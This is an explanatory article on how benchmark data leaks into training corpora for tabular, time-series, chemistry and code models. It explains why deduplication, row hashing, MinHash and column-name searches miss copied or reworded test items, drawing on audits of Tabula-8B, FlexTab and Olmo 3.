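Since nobody knows these frequencies exactly, counting how many benchmark rows match within a single table is safer. With the three invented frequencies above, each benchmark row has about a 753 in 300,000 chance, or 0.25%, of matching a row in an unrelated table of 753 people, so about two of the 753 benchmark rows would match. Even if correlations between the fields made matches a hundred times as common, fewer than a quarter of the benchmark rows would match. If hundreds of rows match on fields like these, either someone copied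 one table from the other or both came from the same source.

For the labour dataset, Gorla and Puduppully report that all 753 rows match, including the labels, and that the matches are all in one T4 archive. They print the first 20 matches, comparing age, the two counts of children, income and the label. Income alone would not identify each woman, since two of the 20 have an income of 10.9 and two others have 14.1, but the combinations of values are all different. They describe the values as identical "across all fields". This can only mean the fields that both tables have, because the benchmark gives the model 22 columns for each woman and the T4 table probably has eight.

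Ecdat's version of the data allows a check on these figures. The first woman there is 32 and has one young child. She worked 1,610 hours at $3.354 an hour, and her family's income was $16,310. Subtracting her earnings leaves about $10,910. The first printed T4 record also describes a woman of 32 with one young child, and it gives an income of 10.9. The same calculation gives the T4 figure for each of the next five women. The T4 table clearly uses records of the same people, even though Ecdat's version has no column for family income without the woman's earnings.

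### Matching price records

Five of Tabula-8B's ten best results were on tables of daily prices. Two of the tables were for Bitcoin, one for Netflix shares and one for Tesla shares. Gorla and Puduppully label the fifth "Yahoo Stock", but it contains figures for the S&P 500, a share index of large US companies. The model receives the date, the trading volume and the day's other prices, and must choose which of four ranges contains the closing price.

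These figures are so precise that a single price is almost an identifier. The benchmark gives Bitcoin's opening price on May 27, 2019 as 8674.072265625. The long tail of digits comes from how a computer stored the number (the fraction is exactly 74/1024). A search for the whole string should produce almost no false positives, but it would miss a copy with the price rounded to 8674.07. A program that accepts small differences would find the rounded copy, but it would also return more chance matches.

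Gorla and Puduppully found the record for that day in three of T4's archives, and the record for April 20, 2021 in four. Each copy included the closing price. They also print one matching record, including the closing price, for each of the other four price series. The date and one exact price are enough to establish these matches. The other prices add little evidence, because a day's opening, high, low and closing prices are usually close together.

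Prices are public facts, so a match does not show that anyone copied the benchmark. Two people can separately download the official price of Tesla shares and get the same number. Bitcoin trades on many exchanges at slightly different prices, so an exact match is stronger evidence of a common source. As with matches on web pages, the origin of the matching data does not affect how to judge the score.

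More importantly, Gorla and Puduppully do not report how many of the price records are in T4. People usually publish price histories as complete tables, so if one day has leaked, the days around it probably have too. But the first Bitcoin dataset runs from 2014 to 2023, and a table saved in 2021 cannot contain prices from 2023. The share of leaked records could be close to 100% for the early years and much lower at the end. Looking up a random sample of dates from each year would give an estimate.

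### Whether training used the matching records

A verified match establishes that the record was in the corpus. The match alone does not support two further claims made about the labour dataset. Gorla and Puduppully write that the model saw every test example, with its label, during training. *A Tale of Two Audits* (Puduppully, 2026), the slides for a talk in April, attributes the 99.6% accuracy on the dataset to "memorization, not generalization".

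Gardner and colleagues trained Tabula-8B on only a small part of T4, about 8 billion of its roughly 100 billion tokens. Training ran for 40,000 steps of about 600 rows each. That makes 24 million rows, just over 1% of the 2.1 billion available, or an average of about six for each of T4's 4 million tables. If training took a few rows from most tables, it used only a few of the labour records. If it took whole tables, it skipped most of them, and the labour table was more likely left out than included. Either way, the model probably did not see all 753 rows of the labour table in this stage of training. It was more likely to have seen the Bitcoin records, because each had three or four copies in T4.

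Even if a table was part of the training data, the model may not have been trained to predict the column that the benchmark tests. For each table, Gardner and colleagues' program chose one column at random from those that looked suitable, and training adjusted the model only to predict that column's value. If the program chose the husband's college attendance for the labour table, the woman's labour-force status would have appeared among the inputs, and training would not have directly rewarded memorising it. With eight columns, all of them suitable, the chance that the program chose `lfp` was one in eight. A list of the tables and target columns used in training would show whether the model was trained to predict `lfp`, and would be more informative here than a more thorough search of T4.

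The model could also have learned these women's records earlier, even if the later training never included the T4 table. Several versions of the labour data have been on the web, and some may be in the undisclosed corpus on which Meta trained Llama 3.

A match also does not prove that the leaked record changed the model's answer. The benchmark's inputs for row 728 give the woman's working hours and wage as zero, so a model that had never seen the data could infer that she was not in the labour force. The Bitcoin task has a similar flaw, because its inputs include an adjusted closing price, which in both printed examples equals the closing price that the model has to place in a range.

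## Deduplication and why it misses copied tables

Gardner and colleagues removed duplicates when they built T4, yet Gorla and Puduppully found the whole labour table in it. Deduplication removes repeats within a corpus, so it leaves in a benchmark table that appears only once.

Developers deduplicate web data because it contains many copies, and training on the same page a hundred times wastes computing power and makes the model more likely to memorise the page. Eggert and colleagues found that only 201 million of TabLib's 627 million tables had distinct contents, so each distinct table occurred about three times on average. Keeping one copy of each would shrink the collection by two-thirds, but it would also leave one copy of every benchmark table in the collection.

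Deduplication compares the corpus with itself, while decontamination compares it with the benchmark. The same tools can do both, which may be why people sometimes assume a deduplicated corpus is uncontaminated. Deduplication reduces how many times a model sees a leaked item, but it can't remove every copy.

### Exact hashing

The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical inputs always give the same number, and different inputs almost never do, so a program can compare short numbers instead of whole tables. It goes through the corpus once, keeps a list of the numbers it has computed, and skips any table whose number is already on the list.

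For TabLib, Eggert and colleagues computed a SHA-256 hash of each table's stored bytes, which contain the column names and data types as well as the values. Renaming a column or deleting the last row produces a completely different hash, so comparing the hashes can't show that the two tables are almost the same.

Gardner and colleagues' program read only one table for each hash, so they expected each dataset to occur at most once in T4. But Gorla and Puduppully found the same Bitcoin record in as many as four of T4's archives, probably because price tables grow by a row every day. Two people who download the Bitcoin price a week apart get tables that differ by seven rows, so the tables have different hashes and exact deduplication keeps both.

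Deduplication may have missed further copies because it used hashes from TabLib, which were computed before Gardner and colleagues filtered the tables. The filters deleted some columns, such as those that were constant or mostly empty, and some rows, such as those with e-mail addresses or program code. If two uploads of a table differ only in an empty column that one person added, their TabLib hashes differ, so deduplication keeps both, and filtering then makes them identical. Hashing the filtered tables and deduplicating again would remove one of them.

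### MinHash and near-copies

To catch near-copies, a program needs a measure of how similar two documents are. The usual choice is Jaccard similarity. The program treats each document as a set of items, such as runs of 13 words, and divides the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Similarity ranges from 0 for documents with nothing in common to 1 for identical documents. Calculating it for every pair would take far too long, since a corpus of 10 million documents contains about 50 trillion pairs.

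MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder devised in 1997 to find duplicate web pages for the search engine AltaVista, avoids most of this work. The program applies a hash function to every run in each document and keeps only the smallest result. For two documents, these smallest results are equal with probability *J*. Every run in the combined set from both documents has the same chance of producing the smallest hash, and the two results are equal exactly when the run that produces it occurs in both documents. The chance of that is the number of shared runs divided by the size of the combined set, which is *J*.

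A single comparison gives little information about *J*, so the program repeats the process with, for example, 100 different hash functions. The document's signature is the list of the smallest numbers, one from each function. The share of positions at which two signatures match is a good estimate of *J*.

Comparing every pair of signatures would still mean trillions of comparisons. The program therefore splits each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares two documents only if they agree on a whole band. It can find these pairs quickly by sorting the documents on each band. Two documents agree on all *r* numbers of a given band with probability *J*^*r*. They disagree somewhere in that band with probability 1 − *J*^*r*, and in every one of the *b* bands with probability (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*. The chance that the program compares them is therefore

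1 − (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*

With 20 bands of five numbers, this gives:

| Similarity of the two documents | Chance that the program compares them |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 30% | about 5% |
| 2.4% | about 1 in 6 million |

These settings suit the usual uses of deduplication, such as finding two copies of a news article with different advertisements around them, but they don't work for finding a short benchmark item on a long page. A 60-word item contains 48 runs of 13 words, and a 2,000-word page that includes the item contains 1,988. The page has all 48 of the item's runs, so the similarity is 48/1,988, or 2.4%. At that similarity, the program would almost certainly never compare the item with the page.

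Loosening the settings to 100 bands of one number each raises the chance of comparing the item with the page to 91%. But the program would also compare 63% of all pairs with a similarity of 1%, which two unrelated pages can reach if they share a cookie notice.

Deduplication also misses an item quoted on two different pages. If each page has 2,000 words and they share nothing else, their similarity is 48/3,928, or 1.2%. Both pages stay in the corpus, and the model may train on the item twice.

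In the same paper, Broder defined a better measure for this purpose, containment, which is the share of the item's runs that occur on the page. Here it is 48/48, or 100%. The overlap score in infini-gram mini is similar, but it is based on matches to the item's strings anywhere in the corpus instead of on a single page. A developer's statement that a corpus has been through MinHash is therefore almost no evidence about whether short benchmark items are in it.

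### How a row hash works and what defeats it

The row is the natural unit to compare in a table, because each row is one benchmark item. To hash a row, a program writes its values as one string, such as `41|0|3|77.0`, and applies a hash function to it. Row hashes can match a copy whose rows have been shuffled. People can shuffle rows freely because their order has no meaning, and doing so changes the hash of the whole table but not the set of row hashes.

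Column order has no meaning either, but a simple row hash fails when it changes. The labour dataset has 23 columns, including the label, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10²² ways. Almost every arrangement gives a different string and therefore a different hash. Sorting the columns by name before hashing works only if both copies use the same names.

Row 728 of the labour dataset shows several other obstacles at once. These are the benchmark's version and the one in T4:

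| Field | UniPredict | T4 |
|---|---|---|
| Row number | Unnamed: 0 = 728 | Unnamed: 0 = 728 |
| Age | age = 41 | age = 41 |
| Children aged 6 or over | kids618 = 3 | k618 = 3 |
| Income apart from the wife's, in thousands | nwifeinc = 77.0 | inc = 77.0 |
| Whether she is in the labour force | lfp = 0 | lfp = no |
| 15 other columns, such as working hours and schooling | present | probably absent |

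Both rows clearly describe the same woman, but only her age and the row number have the same column name and value in both. The number of children and the income have the same values under different column names, so their hashes would match only if the column names were left out. The label has the same column name but a different value, so any hash that includes it would differ.

The missing columns are the main reason the hashes don't match. The T4 table probably has only the row number and the eight columns of carData's version, and a hash of nine values will not match a hash of 23, whatever their order. An evaluator could hash only the fields that both tables have, but to know which columns correspond, they would already have to have found the copy.

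Jaccard similarity doesn't solve this either. If a program treats each row as a set of name-and-value pairs, the two versions of row 728 share two pairs out of 30, or 6.7%. Even if the evaluator translates all the names and codes, so that `k618` counts as `kids618` and "no" counts as 0, the rows share only eight pairs out of 24, or 33%, because T4's version is much narrower. At that similarity, MinHash with 20 bands of five numbers would compare the two rows about 8% of the time.

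Rounding and number formatting can change a row's hash even when the columns match. Gorla and Puduppully print row 235 of the benchmark in full. In that row, the family's income minus the woman's earnings comes to $6,500.88, but the `nwifeinc` column contains 6.5, so somebody must have rounded it. A copy with 6.50088 in that column would have a different row hash, as would a copy that stored the woman's age as 38.0 instead of 38.

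Popular tables go through many such changes because people keep republishing them. Arazi, Shapira and Reichart (2025, *TabSTAR*) found many duplicates on Kaggle and OpenML, another site for sharing datasets, while choosing 350 tables by hand to train a model.

UniPredict seems to contain ten copies of one table. Gorla and Puduppully list the share of the most common label in each dataset, and in ten of them it is 65.1%. The share is the same in a well-known set of medical records from 768 Pima women, 500 of whom did not have diabetes. Nine of the ten have names that refer to diabetes, and the tenth is called "review". If these are all the same records, one leaked table would affect 6% of the benchmark's datasets.

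### Searching by column names

Exact deduplication is unreliable for tables because rows and columns can come in any order, as Gardner and colleagues knew. To check for leaked benchmarks, they compared only column names. They reasoned that a model could learn about a test set from other rows of the same dataset, so whether the dataset was present mattered more than whether particular rows were.

The study used two rules to flag benchmark tables that may have leaked. The "fuzzy" rule flags a table if all its column names occur in a single T4 table. The "strict" rule also requires the two tables to have the same number of columns. For UniPredict, the fuzzy rule flagged 50 of 169 tables and the strict rule flagged 39. Across all five benchmarks, the fuzzy rule flagged 102 of 329 tables and the strict rule flagged 62. The gap was widest for the Grinsztajn benchmark, where the fuzzy rule flagged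 16 of 45 tables and the strict rule flagged four.

The search was meant to cover every table in T4. Gardner and colleagues write that they searched "all 1.55M tables", though the corpus has about 4 million. The lower figure is probably left over from the miscount that the maintainers later corrected. If they did search only 1.55 million tables, they covered less than 40% of the corpus.

Covering every table does not help much when the column names are generic. Any price table with the same seven headings as the Bitcoin benchmark triggers both rules. The flag would be correct for Bitcoin, since the benchmark's records are in T4, but a table of Tesla prices would also have triggered it. Gardner and colleagues looked at some of the flagged tables and found many false matches, though they give no count.

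The opposite error affects the labour dataset, because neither rule could match the renamed columns in T4 to the benchmark. Unless T4 also holds a copy with the original names, the search missed a dataset whose 753 labels were all in the corpus. Gardner and colleagues then compared the model's scores on flagged and unflagged tables, so this error would put a leaked dataset in the supposedly clean group.

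T4's own filters could cause more misses. If someone uploaded a benchmark table unchanged and the filters then removed one mostly empty column, the T4 copy would no longer contain every column name, so neither rule would catch it. A rule that required only 80% of the names would catch this copy but would also raise more false alarms.

### The FlexTab audit

*FlexTab* (Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues, 2026) compares tables by their contents instead of their names. The paper presents a model from the software company SAP for several kinds of prediction on tables. The team checked whether any of 158 evaluation tables were among the about 300,000 tables from public sources in the model's training corpus.

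The first method computes a row hash that ignores column names and column order. It converts each cell to a 64-bit number, adds the numbers in the row, and keeps the lowest 64 bits of the sum. For example, using two-digit hashes instead, if the cells 41, 0, 3 and 77.0 hash to 17, 52, 88 and 34, the sum is 191 and the row hash is its last two digits, 91. Rearranging the columns doesn't change the sum. But if another copy of the table has 77 instead of 77.0, and "77" hashes to 60, the sum is 217 and the row hash is 17, so the two rows no longer match.

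The program then searched for each evaluation table's rows in the training tables with the same number of columns. It flagged an evaluation table if at least 10% of its rows occurred in one training table. It flagged eight of the 158.

Because the program adds up the cells, it can't distinguish a woman with no young children and three older ones from a woman with three young children and no older ones. The 10% threshold prevents most false alarms of this kind. Missed copies are the bigger problem, since the program never compares tables of different widths. It would have missed the labour table in T4 for that reason alone.

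Polewczyk and colleagues therefore added a second search with Armadillo, a neural network that estimates how much two tables overlap. *Alignment-Guided Largest Table Overlap Size Estimation* (2026), a paper on a competing method, explains how it works. Armadillo represents each table as a graph, with one point for every row, column and cell, and links each cell to its row and column. It then condenses the graph into a list of numbers called an embedding. The more closely the embeddings of two tables point in the same direction, the larger the estimated overlap.

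Checking 158 evaluation tables against 300,000 training tables requires about 47 million embedding comparisons, which is little work for a computer. Computing the embeddings takes longer because the program has to read every table. Polewczyk and colleagues used at most 10,000 rows from each training table and still describe this search as less scalable than hashing, though they do not give running times for either method. The row limit also makes copied rows easier to miss. If a training table of a million rows includes 5,000 benchmark rows, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 of them.

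The estimates alone were not good evidence of leakage. Almost every evaluation table had at least one training table with an estimated overlap above 50%, but many of these pairs turned out to be unrelated. Large tables of numbers share many cells by chance, and Armadillo does not show which cells match, so somebody has to open both tables and check. *Shape-Agnostic Table Overlap Discovery* (2026) leaves Armadillo out of a comparison of methods because of this limitation.

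For each evaluation table, Polewczyk and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, judge whether the three most similar training tables were real matches, which gave at most 474 pairs. They checked by hand every pair the agent accepted and confirmed 48. These pairs covered 25 evaluation tables. Row hashing alone had found eight of those tables, about a third of the known cases.

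In nine of the 48 pairs, the training table lacked the column that holds the benchmark's answers. For two of the 25 evaluation tables, every match lacked that column. The other 23 had leaked with it included.

The true number of leaks may be higher than 25, because nobody checked the pairs that the agent rejected or any training table below the top three. Armadillo also learned from exact matches between cells, so it probably gives low estimates for copies with rounded numbers or recoded labels. Polewczyk and colleagues argue that the leaks had little effect on FlexTab's results, but that would not change the count.

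### Applying these methods to T4

The table below compares the methods. The last column gives each method's results, but the corpora and benchmarks differ, so the numbers don't show which method is better.

| Method | Source | Changes it tolerates | Changes that defeat it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole table | Eggert and colleagues | none | any change | 201 million distinct tables out of 627 million |
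| Column names, fuzzy rule | Gardner and colleagues | any change to values or order, added columns | renamed or dropped columns | 102 of 329 tables flagged, many wrongly |
| Column names, strict rule | Gardner and colleagues | any change to values or order | renamed, dropped or added columns | 62 of 329 tables flagged |
| Row hash without column order | Polewczyk and colleagues | new order, renamed columns | rounding, recoding, dropped or added columns | 8 of 158 tables |
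| Embeddings, then an AI agent and manual checks | Polewczyk and colleagues | new order, some missing rows or columns | probably rounding and recoding of many cells | 25 of 158 tables, including those 8 |

The row hash from FlexTab would need only modest hardware to run on T4. One 64-bit number for each of the corpus's 2.1 billion rows takes up about 17 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. The threshold would need to change, though. Gardner and colleagues set a maximum of 1,000 rows per table, and about 30% of the tables have exactly that many, which suggests that they cut longer tables short. A single T4 table could therefore never contain 10% of the rows in an evaluation table with more than 10,000 rows.

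Embedding T4 would take more compute, since it has over 13 times as many tables as FlexTab's corpus. But the number of pairs to check afterwards depends on the size of the benchmark, not the corpus. Checking three candidates for each of the 165 UniPredict datasets would mean 495 pairs, about as many as in the FlexTab audit.

A program could also compare columns by their values, which neither team tried. It could sort the 753 incomes in the labour dataset and hash the list. A copy would then match even if someone had renamed the column, shuffled the rows, recoded the labels and deleted everything else, as long as the incomes had the same rounding. One missing row would break the match, but MinHash could help, because two income columns that differ by a few rows have a Jaccard similarity close to 100%. The method would need to skip columns such as row numbers, which are the same in every table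 of the same length.

Until such methods are common, Gorla and Puduppully recommend that developers report how they looked for contamination, how much of the corpus they searched, and what they found when they allowed inexact matches. They also recommend that evaluators assume widely copied data, such as share prices and Kaggle competitions, has leaked unless there is evidence that it hasn't. That is a sensible default for a benchmark of Kaggle tables, although it would disqualify much of UniPredict.

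### Time series and molecules

Researchers who work with other structured data have the same problem. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 time series forecasting models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% were absent from every model's training data. The rest are unsuitable for comparing all 22 models, because at least one model has trained on each.

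Hashing would miss many of the copies. A subset of one Australian electricity demand dataset circulates under another name, with every value divided by 1,000. One model's training data includes a set of solar power measurements for every US state, at intervals of five minutes and one hour. A benchmark uses only the Alabama part, at intervals of ten minutes, an hour, a day and a week. The hourly values might still match, but the others combine several measurements, so few would appear in the training data even though all the underlying measurements do.

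Matching datasets by name can both miss overlaps and report false ones. One electricity dataset appears under three names, while two collections each contain a ride-sharing dataset with the same name, year and source, but one covers Uber and the other Lyft. Meyer and colleagues conclude that evaluators always have to compare the data itself. Their own count relies on what developers wrote in papers and code, so it misses undocumented use. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), another paper on forecasting models, adds that their audit does not measure how much leakage raised any released model's score.

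Exact matching can miss copied molecules even though chemistry has standard ways to write them down. Some molecules have the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space, so their written forms differ. In *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025) examined a benchmark for predicting which molecules act on a protein. When they ignored the arrangement in space, they found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and the validation data.

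Ignoring differences in spatial arrangement can also merge distinct molecules, since the arrangement sometimes determines whether a drug works. Huang and colleagues checked this risk and found that 3,582 of 382,856 molecules came in more than one arrangement, and only 202 of those had conflicting labels. An evaluator who rounds incomes or ignores column names before comparing tables should make a similar check, for example by counting how many benchmark rows become identical.

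*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes a stricter filter for AI agents that look for outside data to improve a model. A program strips each molecule of salts and electric charge, converts it to a standard identifier, and removes it if it is also in the benchmark. If an outside file contains more than 5% of the test molecules for a task, the program rejects the whole file because the file and the benchmark probably come from the same source. Rejecting the whole file also removes molecules that the matching missed. Each of the rejected sources contained more than 60% of the corresponding test set.

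## Leakage that leaves no matching record

The searches described so far look for some version of a benchmark record. For one of Tabula-8B's ten best results, Gorla and Puduppully found no such record in T4, but unrelated tables revealed at least some of the answers. The dataset is a log of Peloton workouts. Each row gives the date of a workout, such as 11/30/2021, along with other details. The model must name the day of the week, and Tabula-8B got 99.4% right.

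Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for the workouts' ID numbers, timestamps and instructor names, and found no exact match. They then searched for records containing both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday", and found 844 in 24 of T4's archives. Three-quarters (637) came from power-grid monitoring. Others covered bus journeys, Toronto transit delays, mobile network performance and, in one case, prayer times. Gorla and Puduppully call this task leakage because the training data contains the answer to the task but none of the benchmark's records. Methods that compare the benchmark's rows with the corpus's rows therefore cannot detect it.

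### Whether Tabula-8B relied on the 844 records

Gorla and Puduppully report a search for only one date, so the 844 matches don't show how many of the benchmark's other dates occur in T4 with their weekdays. Many probably do, because power grids and transit agencies keep records every day. As with the Bitcoin prices, searching for a random sample of dates would give an estimate. A record counted as a match if it contained both the date and "Tuesday", so some of the 844 may mention Tuesday for another reason. Searching for the same date with each of the other six weekdays would show how common such coincidences are.

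As with the labour records, it is unclear how often this pair appeared in Tabula-8B's training, or whether the model was ever trained to predict the weekday. A random sample of as many rows as were used in training would have included about ten of the 844 records. But the 637 power-grid records were all in one archive, and perhaps in one table, so the true number could be zero or much more than ten. The model may still have learned about weekdays in general from T4, which probably contains thousands of other dates.

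The scores of the other models are more informative. All four started from Llama 3-8B, and all saw four solved examples before each question:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy on the Peloton dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | none | 0.6% |
| Alpaca | general instructions | 21.2% |
| Alpaca with range questions | general instructions and 10,000 questions about number ranges | 94.2% |
| Tabula-8B | T4 | 99.4% |

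Random guessing among seven weekdays would give 14%, so Llama 3's 0.6% suggests that it rarely gave a usable answer, not that it had learned nothing about dates. Alpaca's 21.2% is exactly the share of the most common weekday in the dataset, so it may have given that day as its answer every time. The third model's extra questions were on subjects such as insurance premiums and laptop prices. It never trained on T4 but still got 94.2% right. T4 was therefore not necessary for most of Tabula-8B's score, though this doesn't show how Tabula-8B produced its answers.

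The third model could have learned the weekdays of individual dates during Llama 3's original pretraining, or it could have calculated them from the solved examples. An example dated Friday, January 1, 2021 is enough to work out that November 30 was a Tuesday, because the two dates are 333 days apart, or 47 weeks and four days. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, reporting strong evidence that Llama 3.1-8B, a closely related model, uses addition to answer questions about weekdays. But counting forward a few days from Monday is much easier than converting a calendar date.

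Testing the model on dates that rarely appear in any text, such as those in 2150, would help to separate the two explanations without access to the corpus. A model that recalls pairs of dates and weekdays should do badly on these dates, while a model that calculates the weekday should do about as well as before.

### Contamination or ordinary knowledge

Gorla and Puduppully count the Peloton dataset as contaminated because the model could have recalled each weekday instead of calculating it. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, propose a definition broad enough to cover this. They argue that evaluators should ask whether a model has seen any closely related information that points to the right answer, such as rewordings, fragments of solutions, discussions or synthetic variants of the question. The argument for a broad definition is that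 a developer can delete every copy of a benchmark and still leave the model with an easier way to get the answers than the one the benchmark was meant to test.

The argument against this definition is that it could cover almost everything a model learns. An atlas would contaminate a geography test, and every test of factual knowledge would be contaminated, because a model can know only the facts it has learned. Developers also could not reasonably fix this by removing the weekdays from transit records or deleting Django's release notes.

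Knowing the calendar also doesn't inflate the score in the usual sense. A model that can work out weekdays will do equally well on next month's workouts, so its score fairly predicts its accuracy on new rows. A model that had only memorised dates from T4 would do worse on recent workouts, because the tables in T4 date from 2023 or earlier.

Which view is right depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how well Tabula-8B fills in missing fields in ordinary tables, the score is fair, because that task includes knowing the calendar. Gorla and Puduppully are concerned with a different claim, that training on millions of tables taught the model to reason about how the columns of an unfamiliar table relate to each other. The Peloton score is no evidence for that claim, whether the model recalled the weekdays or calculated them, because the date alone determines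 the weekday and no reasoning across columns is needed.

For this reason, Gorla and Puduppully recommend checking whether each task needs the skill that the benchmark is supposed to test, as well as searching the corpus for the facts behind it. Another of Tabula-8B's ten best results came from a dataset of courses on the teaching site Udemy, which the model must sort into four subjects. The course titles alone are probably enough to do this. Even Alpaca got 94.2% right, against 99.5% for Tabula-8B. The dataset is not among the eight in which Gorla and Puduppully report contamination, but they exclude it along with contaminated ones when they recalculate Tabula-8B's average lead. Contamination and unsuitable tasks both make a score hard to interpret. Cleaning the corpus can remove leaked answers, but an unsuitable task has to be removed from the benchmark.

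### Semantic duplicates in code

The same question arises with programming benchmarks, because many different-looking problems have the same solution. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. The two can differ in wording, programming language or the story around the problem, and the training example can be more general than the test item.

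They looked for such duplicates in a 1% random sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and in all the data for its later training stages. They compared the embedding of each text with those of the benchmark items by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For each benchmark item, they selected either the top 100 or a random 100 from the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each selected text was a duplicate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the duplicates Flash identified.

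Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the 468 test problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. For MBPP, a set of short Python tasks that a beginner could solve, the figure was 100%. The single most similar text was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, so an evaluator who checked only that text would have missed most of the problems with duplicates. The rest of the pretraining data probably contains more duplicates. They found none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. For the ZebraLogic puzzles, they found exact copies but only a few reworded versions.

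Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It did worse when the benchmark item was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds.

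That conclusion is safer for MBPP than for CodeForces. The judge examines 500 pairs for every benchmark item, 100 from each of five datasets, and one wrong acceptance is enough to count the item as contaminated. About 40% of the MBPP candidates were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could explain. CodeForces had 1,150 confirmed pairs for 468 problems, or about one for every 200 candidates. The judge accepted none of the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs in the check, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of one in 200. The second judge presumably removed some errors, but Spiesberger and colleagues give no separate error rate for it. The 76% could therefore be too high as well as too low.

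They also estimate that 40% of the 0.1% of training examples most similar to any given MBPP item are duplicates of it, or about four in 10,000 of all training examples. At that rate, the roughly 350 million texts they searched would contain 140,000 duplicates per item, but elsewhere they give a figure of tens to one hundred. The lower figure probably counts only pairs that the judge examined. The higher one may overstate the rate in web text, because they took the same number of candidates from each dataset, so a small collection of exercises counts as much as a huge collection of web pages.

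### What counts as a duplicate

For CodeForces, the instructions to the judges were looser than the definition. They asked the first judge to look for training problems that could help solve the test problem, and the second to look for problems that supply significant insight into a major part of it. Spiesberger and colleagues had another language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type:

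| How the training example relates to the benchmark item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same words | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite question with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

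Most of the CodeForces duplicates are thus different problems that share an algorithm with the benchmark item, which stretches the usual meaning of a leaked question. For example, one MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring. The judge matched it with a training example that asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, which can be solved with a textbook method called Kadane's algorithm. A programmer who knew the algorithm would still have to notice this connection, which is arguably the hard part.

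Other pairs are closer but hard to avoid. One MBPP item asks for a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function, apparently in C or C++, that attempts the same calculation. The duplicate returns a volume that is a quarter too small, because integer division in those languages turns 4/3 into 1. The judge was right to accept the pair, since it was told to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions, but a model can learn little about the correct answer from this example.

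A figure near 100% is to be expected from any large collection of code when the tasks are as basic as picking out even numbers or sorting a dictionary. MBPP can still show whether a model can write routine functions, but it is weak evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

### How standard filters fare

Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the share of pairs that each would have removed:

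| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule (50 shared characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule (13 shared words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Anthropic's full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (80% similarity) with 13-word containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code embeddings (80% similarity) | not tested | 0.20% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

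No single method removed more than 6.5%, partly because the definition includes different problems that need the same algorithm, which a search for shared wording cannot find. But a quarter of the CodeForces pairs were close copies or simple rewordings, and all the methods together removed less than half that share.

The comparison may also slightly understate how well the filters work. The Olmo team had already filtered part of the data, which may have removed the easiest copies to detect before Spiesberger and colleagues began. The pairs that Olmo 3's own procedure would have caught probably remained because, as with ZebraLogic, the team had not applied it to every training stage or every benchmark.

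These shares also overstate how useful the filters would be in practice. Under this definition, an MBPP item with dozens of duplicates stays contaminated until a filter removes all of them. The shares don't measure whether training on the duplicates raises scores.

### Near-matching wording and changed numbers

An evaluator can look for passages that use similar words in the same order, which is looser than exact matching but stricter than a search by meaning. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a search engine that does this for corpora of over a trillion tokens. The engine compares words by their embeddings and accepts passages in which some words are replaced, added or left out.

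Trying every variation would take too long. If each word in a ten-word phrase had ten alternatives, there would be 10 billion phrases to look up. The program instead builds the phrase one word at a time and drops any beginning that doesn't occur in the corpus. In a search for "olympics gold medal", it first finds words similar to "olympics", then looks for ways to continue each with a word similar to "gold", and then with one similar to "medal". Most combinations never occur in real text, so the list of candidates stays manageable.

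For phrases of equal length, the similarity score is

1 − log_*β*(1 + Σ(*β*^(1 − *c*ᵢ) − 1))

where *c*ᵢ is the cosine similarity of the *i*th pair of words and *β* is 10,000. The result is close to the lowest of the individual similarities. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the two pairs score 0.63 and 0.85, and the phrase scores 0.62. An added or missing word lowers the score further, but only slightly if it is a common word such as "the".

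Yoneda and colleagues tested 2,564 items from seven benchmarks against FineWeb-Edu, a 1.4-trillion-token corpus of educational web text. They used infini-gram mini's scoring method and its 80% cut-off, but with sequences of ten tokens, and counted a sequence as found if the corpus contained a phrase with a similarity to it of at least 0.6. Exact matching flagged 338 items. The softer search flagged another 36, and they confirmed 29 of these by hand. Eighteen of the 29 had slightly different wording or punctuation, and 11 were templates in which the numbers had changed.

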